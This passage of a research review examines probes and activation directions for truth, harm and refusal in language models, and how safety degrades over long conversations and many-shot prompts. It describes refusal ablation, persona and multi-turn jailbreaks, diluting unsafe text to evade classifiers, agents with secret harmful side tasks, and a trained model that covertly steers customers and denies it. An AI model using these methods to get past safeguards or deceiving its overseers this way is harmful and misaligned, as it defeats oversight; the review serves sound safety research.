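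Eight of the nine existing probes fell below chance on the obedience test. They had apparently learned to detect obedience, which usually coincides with truth in ordinary training data. The ninth scored 0.956 on that test but fell below chance on the characters' answers in their original contexts, so it is not a reliable lie detector.

When the team put both answers after the Assistant's prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe recovered from 0.328 to 0.991, so inserting answers that the model didn't write in that context doesn't explain the failures.

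The new probe's training data includes forced wrong answers, which work like opposite day. For example, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, but the label still follows the facts. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since the team designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. The results with characters are more informative, because the training data contained none of them. On Gemma 4 31B, adding the forced answers to the training data raised the AUROC after the character's prompt from 0.215 to 0.988.

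Another of their tests separates the facts from a character's beliefs. The system prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree. On Gemma 3 27B, Lampinen and colleagues' main model, the probe trained on plain statements in a chat had an AUROC of 0.000, so a sentence or two about a character's beliefs was enough to reverse it completely. The new probe scored 0.999.

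That probe therefore kept following the facts when they conflicted with a character's beliefs, although its training data hadn't required it to. Lampinen and colleagues' probe, trained on a similar mixture, reversed after the chakras conversation. When training data allows two interpretations, a probe can learn either one, and researchers can tell which it learned only by testing it where the two disagree.

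Passing the known tests doesn't show that a probe tracks truth either. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on the obedience test, the Nora test and a third test, in which the context makes the false answer more likely. When both answers followed the character's prompt, it scored 0.171. The probe must have been responding to something else that usually accompanies truth, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that many such confounders remain undiscovered. They also tested only single exchanges, with a character assigned at the start.

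### Probes trained on long transcripts

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on much longer and more varied material. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the final reply asserts something that the model has reason to know is false. Usually the earlier text establishes the truth. In most of one set of 8,000 transcripts, the assistant plays an honest or dishonest character for several exchanges before the final question. After either kind of history, the final answer is truthful as often as it is false, so a probe can't classify the answer from the character's record.

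Another 1,764 transcripts are between 5,493 and 190,011 tokens long, with a median of 54,354. In some, the user supplies a long passage from a novel and asks a question about it. In others, the model states a value, reads a long document, and then has to recall a detail. The probes read activations only from the final exchange, so earlier text can affect the probe readings only through attention.

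The team tested the probes on AI agents that worked through long tasks with tools, sometimes with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each step, they added a question about the agent's conduct and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the text of the agents' actions. On BashArena, one of the agents, Qwen3.5 397B, averaged about 66 steps per task.

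These results show that a probe can remain accurate in long contexts, but not that length has no effect on its accuracy. Testing that would require comparing early and late steps of the same kind. Every step from the first harmful action onwards counted as a positive example, so positive examples tended to come late, and a score that simply rose with length would have seemed partly accurate. Honest runs provided late negative examples, which limits this problem. Length did cause some problems on BashArena, where a general question about unrequested actions produced false alarms in long runs, so Hollinsworth and colleagues switched to asking directly about a hidden side task.

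The agents' prompts contained the secret instructions, so these probes could partly rely on copied information, as in the ally and rival game. The team avoided this in another test. They kept only exam questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then used a hint to make it change its answer. For Qwen3.5 9B and larger models, their most flexible probe detected almost perfectly whether the answer still matched the original. But the model's own "Yes" or "No" to a follow-up question was about as accurate, so the probe may have added little in this test.

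A probe's reading can depend heavily on the active persona, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found with a specially trained model. The system prompt told the model whether the user was an enterprise or a free customer. The model steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and denied having this goal, but with free customers it behaved like the original model. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to free customers, even though the weights were identical. The researchers suggest that the persona shown to free customers might be said to "believe" that it has no such goal.

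If they are right, their probe tracks the beliefs of the active persona, whereas von Klinski and colleagues' probe mostly tracks those of the default Assistant. A probe trained across roles may therefore learn something different depending on whose beliefs were used to label the data. A developer who wants to protect users from false claims about chakras needs a probe that tracks the Assistant's beliefs. Detecting when a character says something it believes is false would require labels based on that character's beliefs.

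### Readings that remain open

The chakras reversal still has two plausible explanations. The probe may track what the current speaker claims or seems to believe, while the activations still encode the factual answer along another direction. Or the activations may no longer encode the factual answer to those questions at all, because the model is using the conversation instead of what it learned in training.

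A probe fitted across many characters and tested on new characters and topics could help decide between the two readings. If it recovered the facts during the chakras conversation, the first reading would be right. A score near chance would favour the second, though a linear probe could also miss information stored in a more complicated form. Even if the second reading were right, the knowledge would still be in the model's weights.

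Lampinen and colleagues saw a partial recovery after adding an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier claims. This result is compatible with both readings. The factual answer could have been present all along, or the model could have retrieved it from its weights only when the conversation prompted it to.

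## Harmfulness and refusal signals over repeated turns

Like probes for truth, probes for harm can pick up a correlated property instead. They may detect refusal, because the harmful requests in ordinary data are usually also the ones a chat model refuses. The distinction matters when a model starts helping with something it refused at turn 1, since it may have stopped representing the request as harmful, or it may still represent it as harmful and comply anyway.

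### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found the direction that later studies use to measure refusal. In 13 open chat models, they recorded activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at the tokens that the chat format adds between the user's message and the reply, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave a candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

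To test the direction, they removed it from the activations. For an activation h and a unit vector v, this operation, called directional ablation, is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Ablation sets the activation's projection onto the direction to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. With the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) from the first section's example, the activation (4, 3) becomes (1.12, −0.84). Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer of them after ablation at every layer and token. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked about the benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

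That reply doesn't show whether Gemma had come to represent yoga as harmful or was only producing a typical refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to tell these apart. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last token before the reply grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The researchers extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second.

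They then had the model answer "Certainly" or "No" to a question, added to harmless instructions, about whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". The "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction isn't just another refusal direction, because a refusal wouldn't begin that way. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, since the model could be either judging the prompt harmless or starting to refuse.

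*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found that 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, have different directions. But steering along any of them had much the same effect, so projecting onto a single refusal direction still gives a useful summary.

### Registering harm and complying

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmfulness and refusal directions to study how jailbreaks work. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27, where a request can activate one without the other. The team took readings at layer 27 for three kinds of successful jailbreak. They also built a harmfulness direction from the first 32 tokens of replies to look for a harm signal as the model writes.

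| Request | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Model's response | Harm signal during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Low | Low | Helps | Low |
| Harmful, asked plainly | High | High | Usually refuses | – |
| Harmful, with an assigned persona | High | Low | Complies | High |
| Harmful, reworded | Low | High | Complies | High |
| Harmful, disguised as code | Low | Low | Complies | Moderate |

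The request with an assigned persona is the clearest case of a model representing a request as harmful and still complying, and it suggests one way a persona could lead to the harmful replies Lu and colleagues measured. The reworded request is harder to explain because the model complied even though the refusal signal was high. This projection alone therefore doesn't determine what the model does.

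Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects that its replies are harmful, but that this does not lead it to refuse. The readings support a narrower claim, because the direction for replies comes from comparing harmful text with harmless text written for other prompts. A high reading could therefore partly reflect the subject matter.

Their training experiment gives better evidence that the missing link between the two signals matters. They trained models so that harmful requests activate both directions together. The average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Ordinary training on the same examples reduced the rates only to 15.7% and 25.7%, and made both models refuse harmless requests more often. The new method also included a term that kept the model's replies to harmless requests close to the original ones,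 so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the link.

### Harm signals as a conversation grows

Chua and colleagues analysed single requests. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues studied conversations that approach a harmful subject gradually. They used Llama 3 8B and a version with "circuit breakers", extra training meant to interrupt the model when it starts to produce harmful text. This training works well against single-turn jailbreaks, but 54.2% of the team's automated multi-turn attempts against it still succeeded.

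The researchers trained a small neural network as a probe to separate harmful from harmless replies in single exchanges. It classified more than 99% of new tokens correctly. They then took five conversations that had ended in a harmful reply, kept the wording of each reply fixed, and varied how many of the preceding turns were in the context.

The probe tended to classify a smaller share of the same reply's tokens as harmful when the context included more turns. In most of the conversations, this share dropped sharply as soon as the researchers added the exchange just before the final one, which is more abrupt than a gradual build-up would predict. The share rose again when they replaced the whole history with a direct request for the same content.

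Presenting the whole history as one long user message gave nearly identical results, so the shift doesn't seem to have depended on the model treating the earlier replies as its own. Blocking attention to those replies raised the share of harmful tokens in some conversations and hardly changed it in others.

Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that no single message in such a conversation contains enough explicit harm to trigger a refusal, so the model's activations stay in a benign region throughout. But they trained their probe only on single exchanges and applied it to longer conversations, and they acknowledge that it may be detecting some difference between the two other than harmfulness. As with the frozen truth probes, a lower score could also mean that harm is still readable, but along a different direction.

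In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a harmfulness direction to the final turns of multi-turn conversations, using harmful and harmless goals on matching topics. They measured how well this direction separated harmful from harmless conversations at earlier and later stages, using activations at the end of the user's message. Separation improved as the conversations went on. It was best with the full history in context, and generally worse when they removed the history or merged it into a single message.

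The two results are compatible because a probe trained on single exchanges can miss harm in a long conversation that a direction fitted to long conversations detects. The studies also used different text, the user's message in Husieva and Alvarez and the model's reply in Bullwinkel and colleagues. A model could represent a request as harmful but its own reply as fairly benign.

Husieva and Alvarez suggest that separation may improve because later messages state the harmful aim more openly, not because a harm signal accumulates in the model. They also found that their harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with a direction separating successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a stand-in for refusal. This fits the idea that models can represent harm without refusing, but Husieva and Alvarez didn't steer along any of these directions to see whether the replies would change.

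*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a refusal projection in Llama 3 8B of 2.35 for a harmful request asked directly, and of 0.13, 0.08 and −0.008 over three turns of a conversation with the same aim. An extra turn doesn't have this effect by itself. When *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed one harmless question and answer on a related topic before each harmful request, the share of requests that activated a refusal-based detector fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%.

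### Replies under persistent pressure

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed much longer conversations but analysed only the text. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of the tested model played a user who kept pursuing the original request. Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

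The researchers measure a conversation's length by depth, which is a count of single messages. The opening request is depth 0 and the model's replies are at odd depths, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the 51st. For the short conversations, they generated two versions of every message up to depth 11, which gives 2,048 possible conversations, and repeated this with ten random seeds. For the long ones, they ran 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request.

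| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline in safe replies came early. Their share fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first and sixth replies, and by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45.

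Salmani and Lewis argue that the model's replies depend on the conversation's history as well as the latest message. They had Llama Guard label the simulated user's messages too. The share labelled safe generally rose over the conversation and mostly stayed near or above 50% after depths of about 30 to 40. The model's replies became less safe even as the user's messages grew milder, whereas they should have become safer if only the latest message mattered. Salmani and Lewis suggest that once a model has given an unsafe reply, that reply stays in the context and makes further ones more likely.

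The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that a mildly worded message can still pursue a harmful aim. "How much of it would I need?" is harmless on its own, but not when "it" refers to a dangerous substance from ten messages earlier. The earlier conversation matters here too, but only because the model needs it to identify what the user is asking for. The model might respond the same way to a single message that stated the whole request indirectly.

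Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone explains the decline, because the number of turns, the repeated requests and the model's earlier replies all increased together. A better test would keep every user message the same and replace the model's earlier unsafe replies with refusals. If the final reply then became safe, the earlier unsafe replies would be part of the cause. The study also used only two requests, which is too few to show how common the problem is.

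### Fixed follow-up questions

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, fixed all the user's messages in advance, whereas Salmani and Lewis's simulated user could adapt to the model's replies. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 500 medical conversations of three turns each. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, says they intend to treat it themselves and asks for guidance on medication. In the two follow-ups, the user pursues the same plan in other terms, for instance by asking a general or hypothetical question.

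The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. This rate ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. About a fifth of the conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third reply. Another model labelled the replies, and its labels matched physicians' judgments on 94.3% of the sample they checked.

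Salmani and Lewis suspect that the conversation history influences the model too much, but the failures here may occur because it influences the model too little. Asking what doctors usually prescribe for an infection is an ordinary question. Jamil and Schmitt count a specific answer as unsafe because the user has already announced a plan to treat a dangerous condition alone. A model that responded only to the latest message would therefore fail this test. Either cause could make the share of safe replies fall, so the fall doesn't show which one is responsible.

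The follow-up questions differ from one another, and the study didn't test them without the preceding turns, so some of the change between turns could come from the questions themselves. The third-turn results therefore also don't show that models recover with time.

### Dilution and length

A warning sign early in a conversation could lose influence because the context is long, or because harmless text makes up most of it. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separated these effects in 15 safety classifiers. Developers often use such classifiers to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Since the classifiers don't hold conversations themselves, the results don't directly show how a chat model would behave.

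In the main test, the team placed a piece of unsafe text among harmless Wikipedia passages, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. For comparison, they filled inputs of the same lengths with copies of the unsafe text.

| Added text | Unsafe text detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless passages | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Copies of the unsafe text | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

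Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution causes most of the decline in detection and length causes less. The 18 points may understate the effect of length, because every extra copy gives the classifier another chance to detect the problem. Still, the difference between the two tests is large, and the classifiers identified safe text about as well at the longest length as at the shortest.

The team traced the failure to attention in six of the classifiers. At the token where the classifier makes its decision, the share of attention going to the unsafe text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the researchers added harmless text around it. When the classifiers had access to only the unsafe text, average detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Strengthening attention to that text in a small set of attention heads (the units that select which earlier tokens to draw on) raised detection by up to 6.4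 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads did not help.

Dilution is a less convincing explanation for Salmani and Lewis's results. Their simulated user kept returning to the harmful request, so the context more closely resembled the one filled with copies of the unsafe text. Dilution could matter more in a long working session, where one troubling message is surrounded by hundreds of ordinary ones.

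Salmani and Lewis's judge, Llama Guard 4, was one of the 15 classifiers LongGuard tested, and its detection rate fell from 55.5% to 7.3% as harmless text was added. If it also missed more harm as Salmani and Lewis's conversations grew, the user's messages could have seemed to become milder when they hadn't. The same error would have made the model's replies look safer, so it can't explain their decline in safety. Salmani and Lewis note that a judge can also overestimate harm, because a hostile conversation may influence how it scores an ambiguous reply.

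Padding affects refusal differently in different chat models. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks to carry out with tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. The main comparison used random tokens, which, unlike prompts full of examples, contain no answers to imitate. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell by at least half from about 80%, while GPT-5 refused nearly as often as before.

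Grok 4 Fast refused less often under padding, but it did not get better at harmful tasks, and by 200,000 tokens it was failing harmless ones too. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that some of the extra refusals were unrelated to safety training. A change in refusal rate under padding is therefore poor evidence that a model has become more or less willing to cause harm.

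## How many examples in one prompt shift behaviour

A many-shot prompt gives the model examples to imitate, unlike the padding in Hadeliya and colleagues' tests. It contains tens or hundreds of exchanges that all show the same behaviour, followed by a new question, which the model tends to answer in the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used repeated examples of harmful dialogue to overcome models' refusals.

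These prompts are useful for studying drift because a researcher can add one example at a time and change little else. In an ordinary conversation, the length, the topic and the user's mood all change together.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues described the effect of extra examples with a power law, which Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, later compared with other formulas. Let L(n) be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the nth response in the prompt, so that a low L means a likely response. The law is

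L(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

where C sets the starting point, α sets how quickly extra examples take effect, and K is the level at which the curve flattens out. If K is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic scales, and α is its slope.

Safety training could change the starting point, the slope or both. Suppose α is 0.5 and K is 0, so every fourfold increase in n halves L. The last column shows the effect of training that doubles C and leaves α unchanged.

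| Position n | L(n) with C = 4 | Probability with C = 4 | Probability with C = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 77.9% | 60.7% |

At the first position, the training makes the unwanted response about 55 times less likely, so it would look successful in any test with short prompts. But an attacker can undo this effect with four times as many examples. Training that reduced α would be a more lasting defence.

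To test what further training changes, Arora and colleagues built small models from scratch on synthetic text from five known sources, trained them further to favour one, and then used examples in the prompt to shift them back towards the others. A small amount of further training mostly lowered the probability the models gave the other sources before seeing any examples, and left what they had learned about those sources intact. Larger amounts reduced that knowledge too.

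Arora and colleagues then compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. The training had lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the behaviour came back. This supports the pessimistic reading, in which safety training lowers this starting probability but does little to stop the model learning from examples. The comparison covers only one pair of models, though, and Arora and colleagues suggest that the instruction training may have been too small compared with the original training.

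The starting probability in this comparison also comes from fitting a curve, and several curves fit the data about equally well. Arora and colleagues tried four formulas on seven instruction-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were all between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but only on the synthetic text. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

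### Examples as evidence

A Bayesian account starts from two hypotheses about the text in the prompt. Under c, the speaker has some persona, such as a narcissistic one, and under c′ the speaker doesn't. For a prompt x, Bayes' theorem gives

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, which is how strongly the model favours the persona before it reads any examples. The second is the evidence from the examples. If an answer in the prompt is twice as likely under c as under c′, it doubles the odds, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds. Ten such answers multiply the odds by about 1,000.

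*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) makes two additions to this. One lets later examples count for less than earlier ones, to match the power law. If the evidence from the nth example falls as n^(−α), the total from N examples grows as N^(1−α). With α = 0.5, for instance, four times as many examples provide twice as much evidence.

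Their other addition is steering. Suppose a logistic probe can read the persona from an activation h, so that the log-odds are w · h plus a constant. Adding m times a direction v to the activation then changes the log-odds by m(w · v), whatever the prompt says. Bigelow and colleagues therefore treat steering as a change to the prior. The full formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, a is how much each unit of steering adds, b is the prior log-odds and γ scales the evidence. The sigmoid function σ from the first section turns the log-odds into a probability. The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, at

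N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the simplest case, α is 0 and every example counts equally. Suppose the log-odds start at −5, each example adds 0.1, and a fixed amount of steering adds 2.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 20 | −3 | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 30 | −2 | 11.9% | 50% |
| 50 | 0 | 50% | 88.1% |
| 80 | +3 | 95.3% | 99.3% |

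The first 20 examples raise the probability by only 4 percentage points. Examples 41 to 60 raise it by 46 points, from 27% to 73%, although they provide the same amount of evidence. A sudden change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. A developer who tested only up to 20 examples would see almost no change and might conclude that the model was robust.

Steering moves the midpoint from 50 examples to 30. If later examples counted for less, the same steering would move the midpoint further. With α = 0.5 and γ chosen to keep the unsteered midpoint at 50, the midpoint falls to 18, because steering replaces the late examples, which add the least.

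### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,000 yes/no questions for each of five personas. One persona was psychopathic, one Machiavellian and one narcissistic, and the other two held different forms of nihilism. Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement. "Yes" fitted the persona for half of the questions, so a model couldn't match the persona by always giving the same answer. The prompts held up to 128 examples, and the team measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at many steering strengths.

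The formula's predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour, and the correlation for the crossover point N* was 0.97. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and for Llama 3.1 70B, which began to match the personas after only a few examples. A more capable model can therefore take on an unwanted persona more quickly, because it learns better from examples.

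The 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds because the held-out data differed only in steering strength, with the same personas and numbers of examples, so the test mostly measured interpolation. It doesn't show that the formula could predict behaviour for a new persona or at 1,000 examples. The formula also describes averages over 100 random sets of examples. If each prompt switched abruptly, some after 10 examples and others after 40, the average would still rise smoothly.

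The formula also fails under strong steering. Beyond a certain strength, which differed between personas, the answers moved towards an even split between "Yes" and "No", even after many examples. Another limitation is that the formula allows for only two hypotheses. A real model might also treat a long run of bad answers as an attempt to manipulate it, and more examples could make this third hypothesis more likely.

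"Belief" in this work means the probability implied by the model's answers. A model that answers "Yes" to a narcissist's statements after 50 such answers may only be continuing the pattern, so the results are compatible with role-play. To show that the persona's values affect other choices, researchers would have to ask the model about something the examples didn't cover.

### Narrow examples and unrelated questions

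Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, can also come from a prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, credit this finding to Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, who put narrow harmful examples in the context and got misaligned answers to unrelated questions. According to Liu and colleagues, the earlier team attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

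Liu and colleagues tested whether the model is influenced by the harmful text in the prompt itself or by its layout as a series of exchanges, with the last reply left for the model to fill in. They took eight answers that gave reckless financial advice and presented them either as example replies to users' questions or as excerpts from documents for the model to consult, with the same wording but without the questions. They then put 64 other questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro and used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether each reply was coherent and misaligned. They repeated this with ten separate sets of answers, and again with reckless advice about extreme sports.

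| Topic of the eight answers | Misaligned replies after example exchanges | Misaligned replies after documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% |

The gap appeared with all ten sets. It hardly shrank when the team kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime (28.6% against 1.1% for finance). In one case, a user felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home when the prompt contained the example exchanges, but suggested learning a few basic phrases and building a community when it contained the documents. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced which reply found much the same rates as the judge.

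Further tests with one set of financial answers narrow down the cause.

| Presentation of the same answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Example exchanges, with the last reply left open | 37.5% |
| Exchanges labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Exchanges labelled as cases involving other people | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in its style | 52.3% |
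| Documents to consult | 0% |
| The same documents, with an instruction to continue in their style | 68.0% |

The effect needs both harmful content and a cue to continue it. The question-and-answer layout can't be the cause, because it had almost no effect when the labels presented the exchanges as something other than behaviour to continue. Harmful text alone isn't enough either, and no replies were misaligned when the team paired the instruction to continue with sensible advice of the same length. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a model that simply follows instructions would behave the same way when told to continue, so these tests don't identify a mechanism inside the model.

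The Bayesian account can explain the difference between examples and documents. A helpful assistant is very unlikely to write bad advice, so an example reply containing it is strong evidence for a reckless persona. A document containing bad advice is only weak evidence about the persona, because a helpful assistant might well be given such a document. However, this explanation comes after the fact, and another of the study's results fits it less well.

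### Harmful replies in the model's own turns

In the test most relevant to long conversations, Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers into genuine earlier turns, as if Gemini had already given them, then asked new questions chosen to bring out bad traits. With no instruction to continue, 4.8% of Gemini's replies were misaligned after the financial answers and 1.0% after the sports ones. When example exchanges were written into a single prompt instead, 53 to 68% of replies to the same questions were misaligned, depending on the topic and layout.

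Harmful replies in the model's own turns had a far weaker effect than examples in a block of text. Their effect should have been at least as strong if earlier replies were simply evidence about the model's persona. One possible reason for the difference is that chat training teaches a model to treat a new question as a fresh request. Another is that the model processes text it didn't write differently from its own, as G. and Lindsey found with other models. Eight harmful replies in the history were not enough to make this model broadly misaligned, which counts against any simple claim that a model takes on the character of its earlier replies.

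This is consistent with Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's delusional replies predicted more such replies. Their users kept discussing the same delusion, whereas Liu and colleagues changed the subject. Carrying a persona over to unrelated questions is a different effect from continuing on a topic, and it seems harder to produce.

When the final message told the model to continue in the same style, Gemini's rate after the financial answers rose to 52.4%. It rose to 44.8% when the harmful answers appeared as tool output. The source of the answers made a larger difference for Grok 4.1, whose rate was 35.2% when they were presented as its own earlier replies and 1.0% when they were presented as tool output.

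GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies in a smaller test, after either examples or documents. With only 32 replies per condition, the test could have missed a true rate of up to about 9%, but not a rate like Gemini's. Most of the open models the team tried refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples.

In a separate test, Gemini's share of misaligned replies was about 40% after two, four or eight financial examples, but fell to 27.4% after 16 and 7.8% after 64, as refusals became more common. This is the opposite of the trend the power law predicts. It might mean that a long run of reckless advice makes the manipulation easier to detect, in line with the third hypothesis, which Bigelow and colleagues' formula leaves out. But the test used only one set of examples, so the decline could also come from the particular examples added.

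### Five judgments and fifty

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether the effect of earlier judgments builds up in a more ordinary setting, where a model judges many items in one conversation. Companies do this to save money when they use models to review code or moderate comments. The test used 12 models and three kinds of judgment: whether code is ready for use, whether a comment is appropriate and whether a meal is healthy. Each item appeared either in a new conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments. In the skewed histories, either 90% of the earlier answers were "yes" or 90% were "no".

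The model's usual answer changed in 15.3% of the comparisons with a new conversation. The length of the history had no measurable effect on the size of the shift. The correlation was −0.001 overall and close to zero for each kind of skewed history. Temkit concludes that gradual Bayesian updating doesn't fit the results, because 50 judgments had no more effect than five. No test used one to four judgments, so the shift could have levelled off anywhere in that range.

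The direction of the histories' effect is less clear than its lack of growth. Temkit describes the average effect as a pull towards "no". But the study's formula measures movement towards the answer that dominates the history, and histories full of "no" scored −11.3 points, which would mean they made "no" less likely. A follow-up on code review supports that reading. It measured output probabilities in two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, and histories skewed towards either answer made "Yes" more likely. The two models started with only a 13 to 14% chance of "Yes" on those items, which is too low for a drop of the size that the scores imply.

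The skew may also have had little effect. Balanced histories, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no", scored −10.1 points, almost the same as histories full of "no". Temkit also placed five "no"-skewed judgments at the start, at the end or throughout a balanced history of 50, and the scores were −36 to −39 points for the same two small models. Temkit takes this as evidence that position doesn't matter, but balanced histories alone had scored −30 for one model and −45 for the other, so the five skewed judgments may have added nothing.

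When Temkit replaced the judgments with 50 factual questions and answers, the scores shrank to −5 and −18. The main change therefore seems to be between having no earlier judgments and having some, which would also explain why 50 had no more effect than five. Llama 3.2 3B is a partial exception, since its probability of "Yes" rose by 4 to 13 points between five judgments and 50.

These results are a poor test of the Bayesian account because the earlier judgments were all correct. The histories full of "no" contained bad code, which a fair reviewer and a harsh one would both have rejected. Each rejection therefore provides almost no evidence about which reviewer the model is acting as, and the log-odds should barely move however many rejections there are. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every example was an answer that the default Assistant would usually not give. A better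 test would fill the history with wrong judgments, such as rejections of good code, which Temkit notes might have a different effect.

### Activations from one example to the next

Almost all of these results are about output. Arora and colleagues measured the probabilities of responses, and Temkit measured answers and output probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues steered activations but judged the effect by the answers. Their formula describes a quantity that behaves like accumulating evidence, but nobody has shown that the model stores such a quantity along a direction in its activations.

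Liu and colleagues examined activations in the open model gpt-oss-20B. They computed a direction for the effect of combining harmful content with an instruction to continue, beyond the effect of either one alone. On new questions, projections onto this direction rose as expected, including for sports advice when the direction came from financial advice. Steering against the direction reduced the rate of misaligned replies from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but this was no better than steering with random directions. Steering along it didn't produce misalignment. These results suggest that the direction correlates with the effect but doesn't control it.

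A direction taken from models with emergent misalignment in their weights would be a doubtful substitute. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that such directions can depend on the training data. Removing a direction computed from a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. They also found that models trained this way misbehaved more on questions that resembled their training data, but saw no such pattern in models prompted to play an evil persona.

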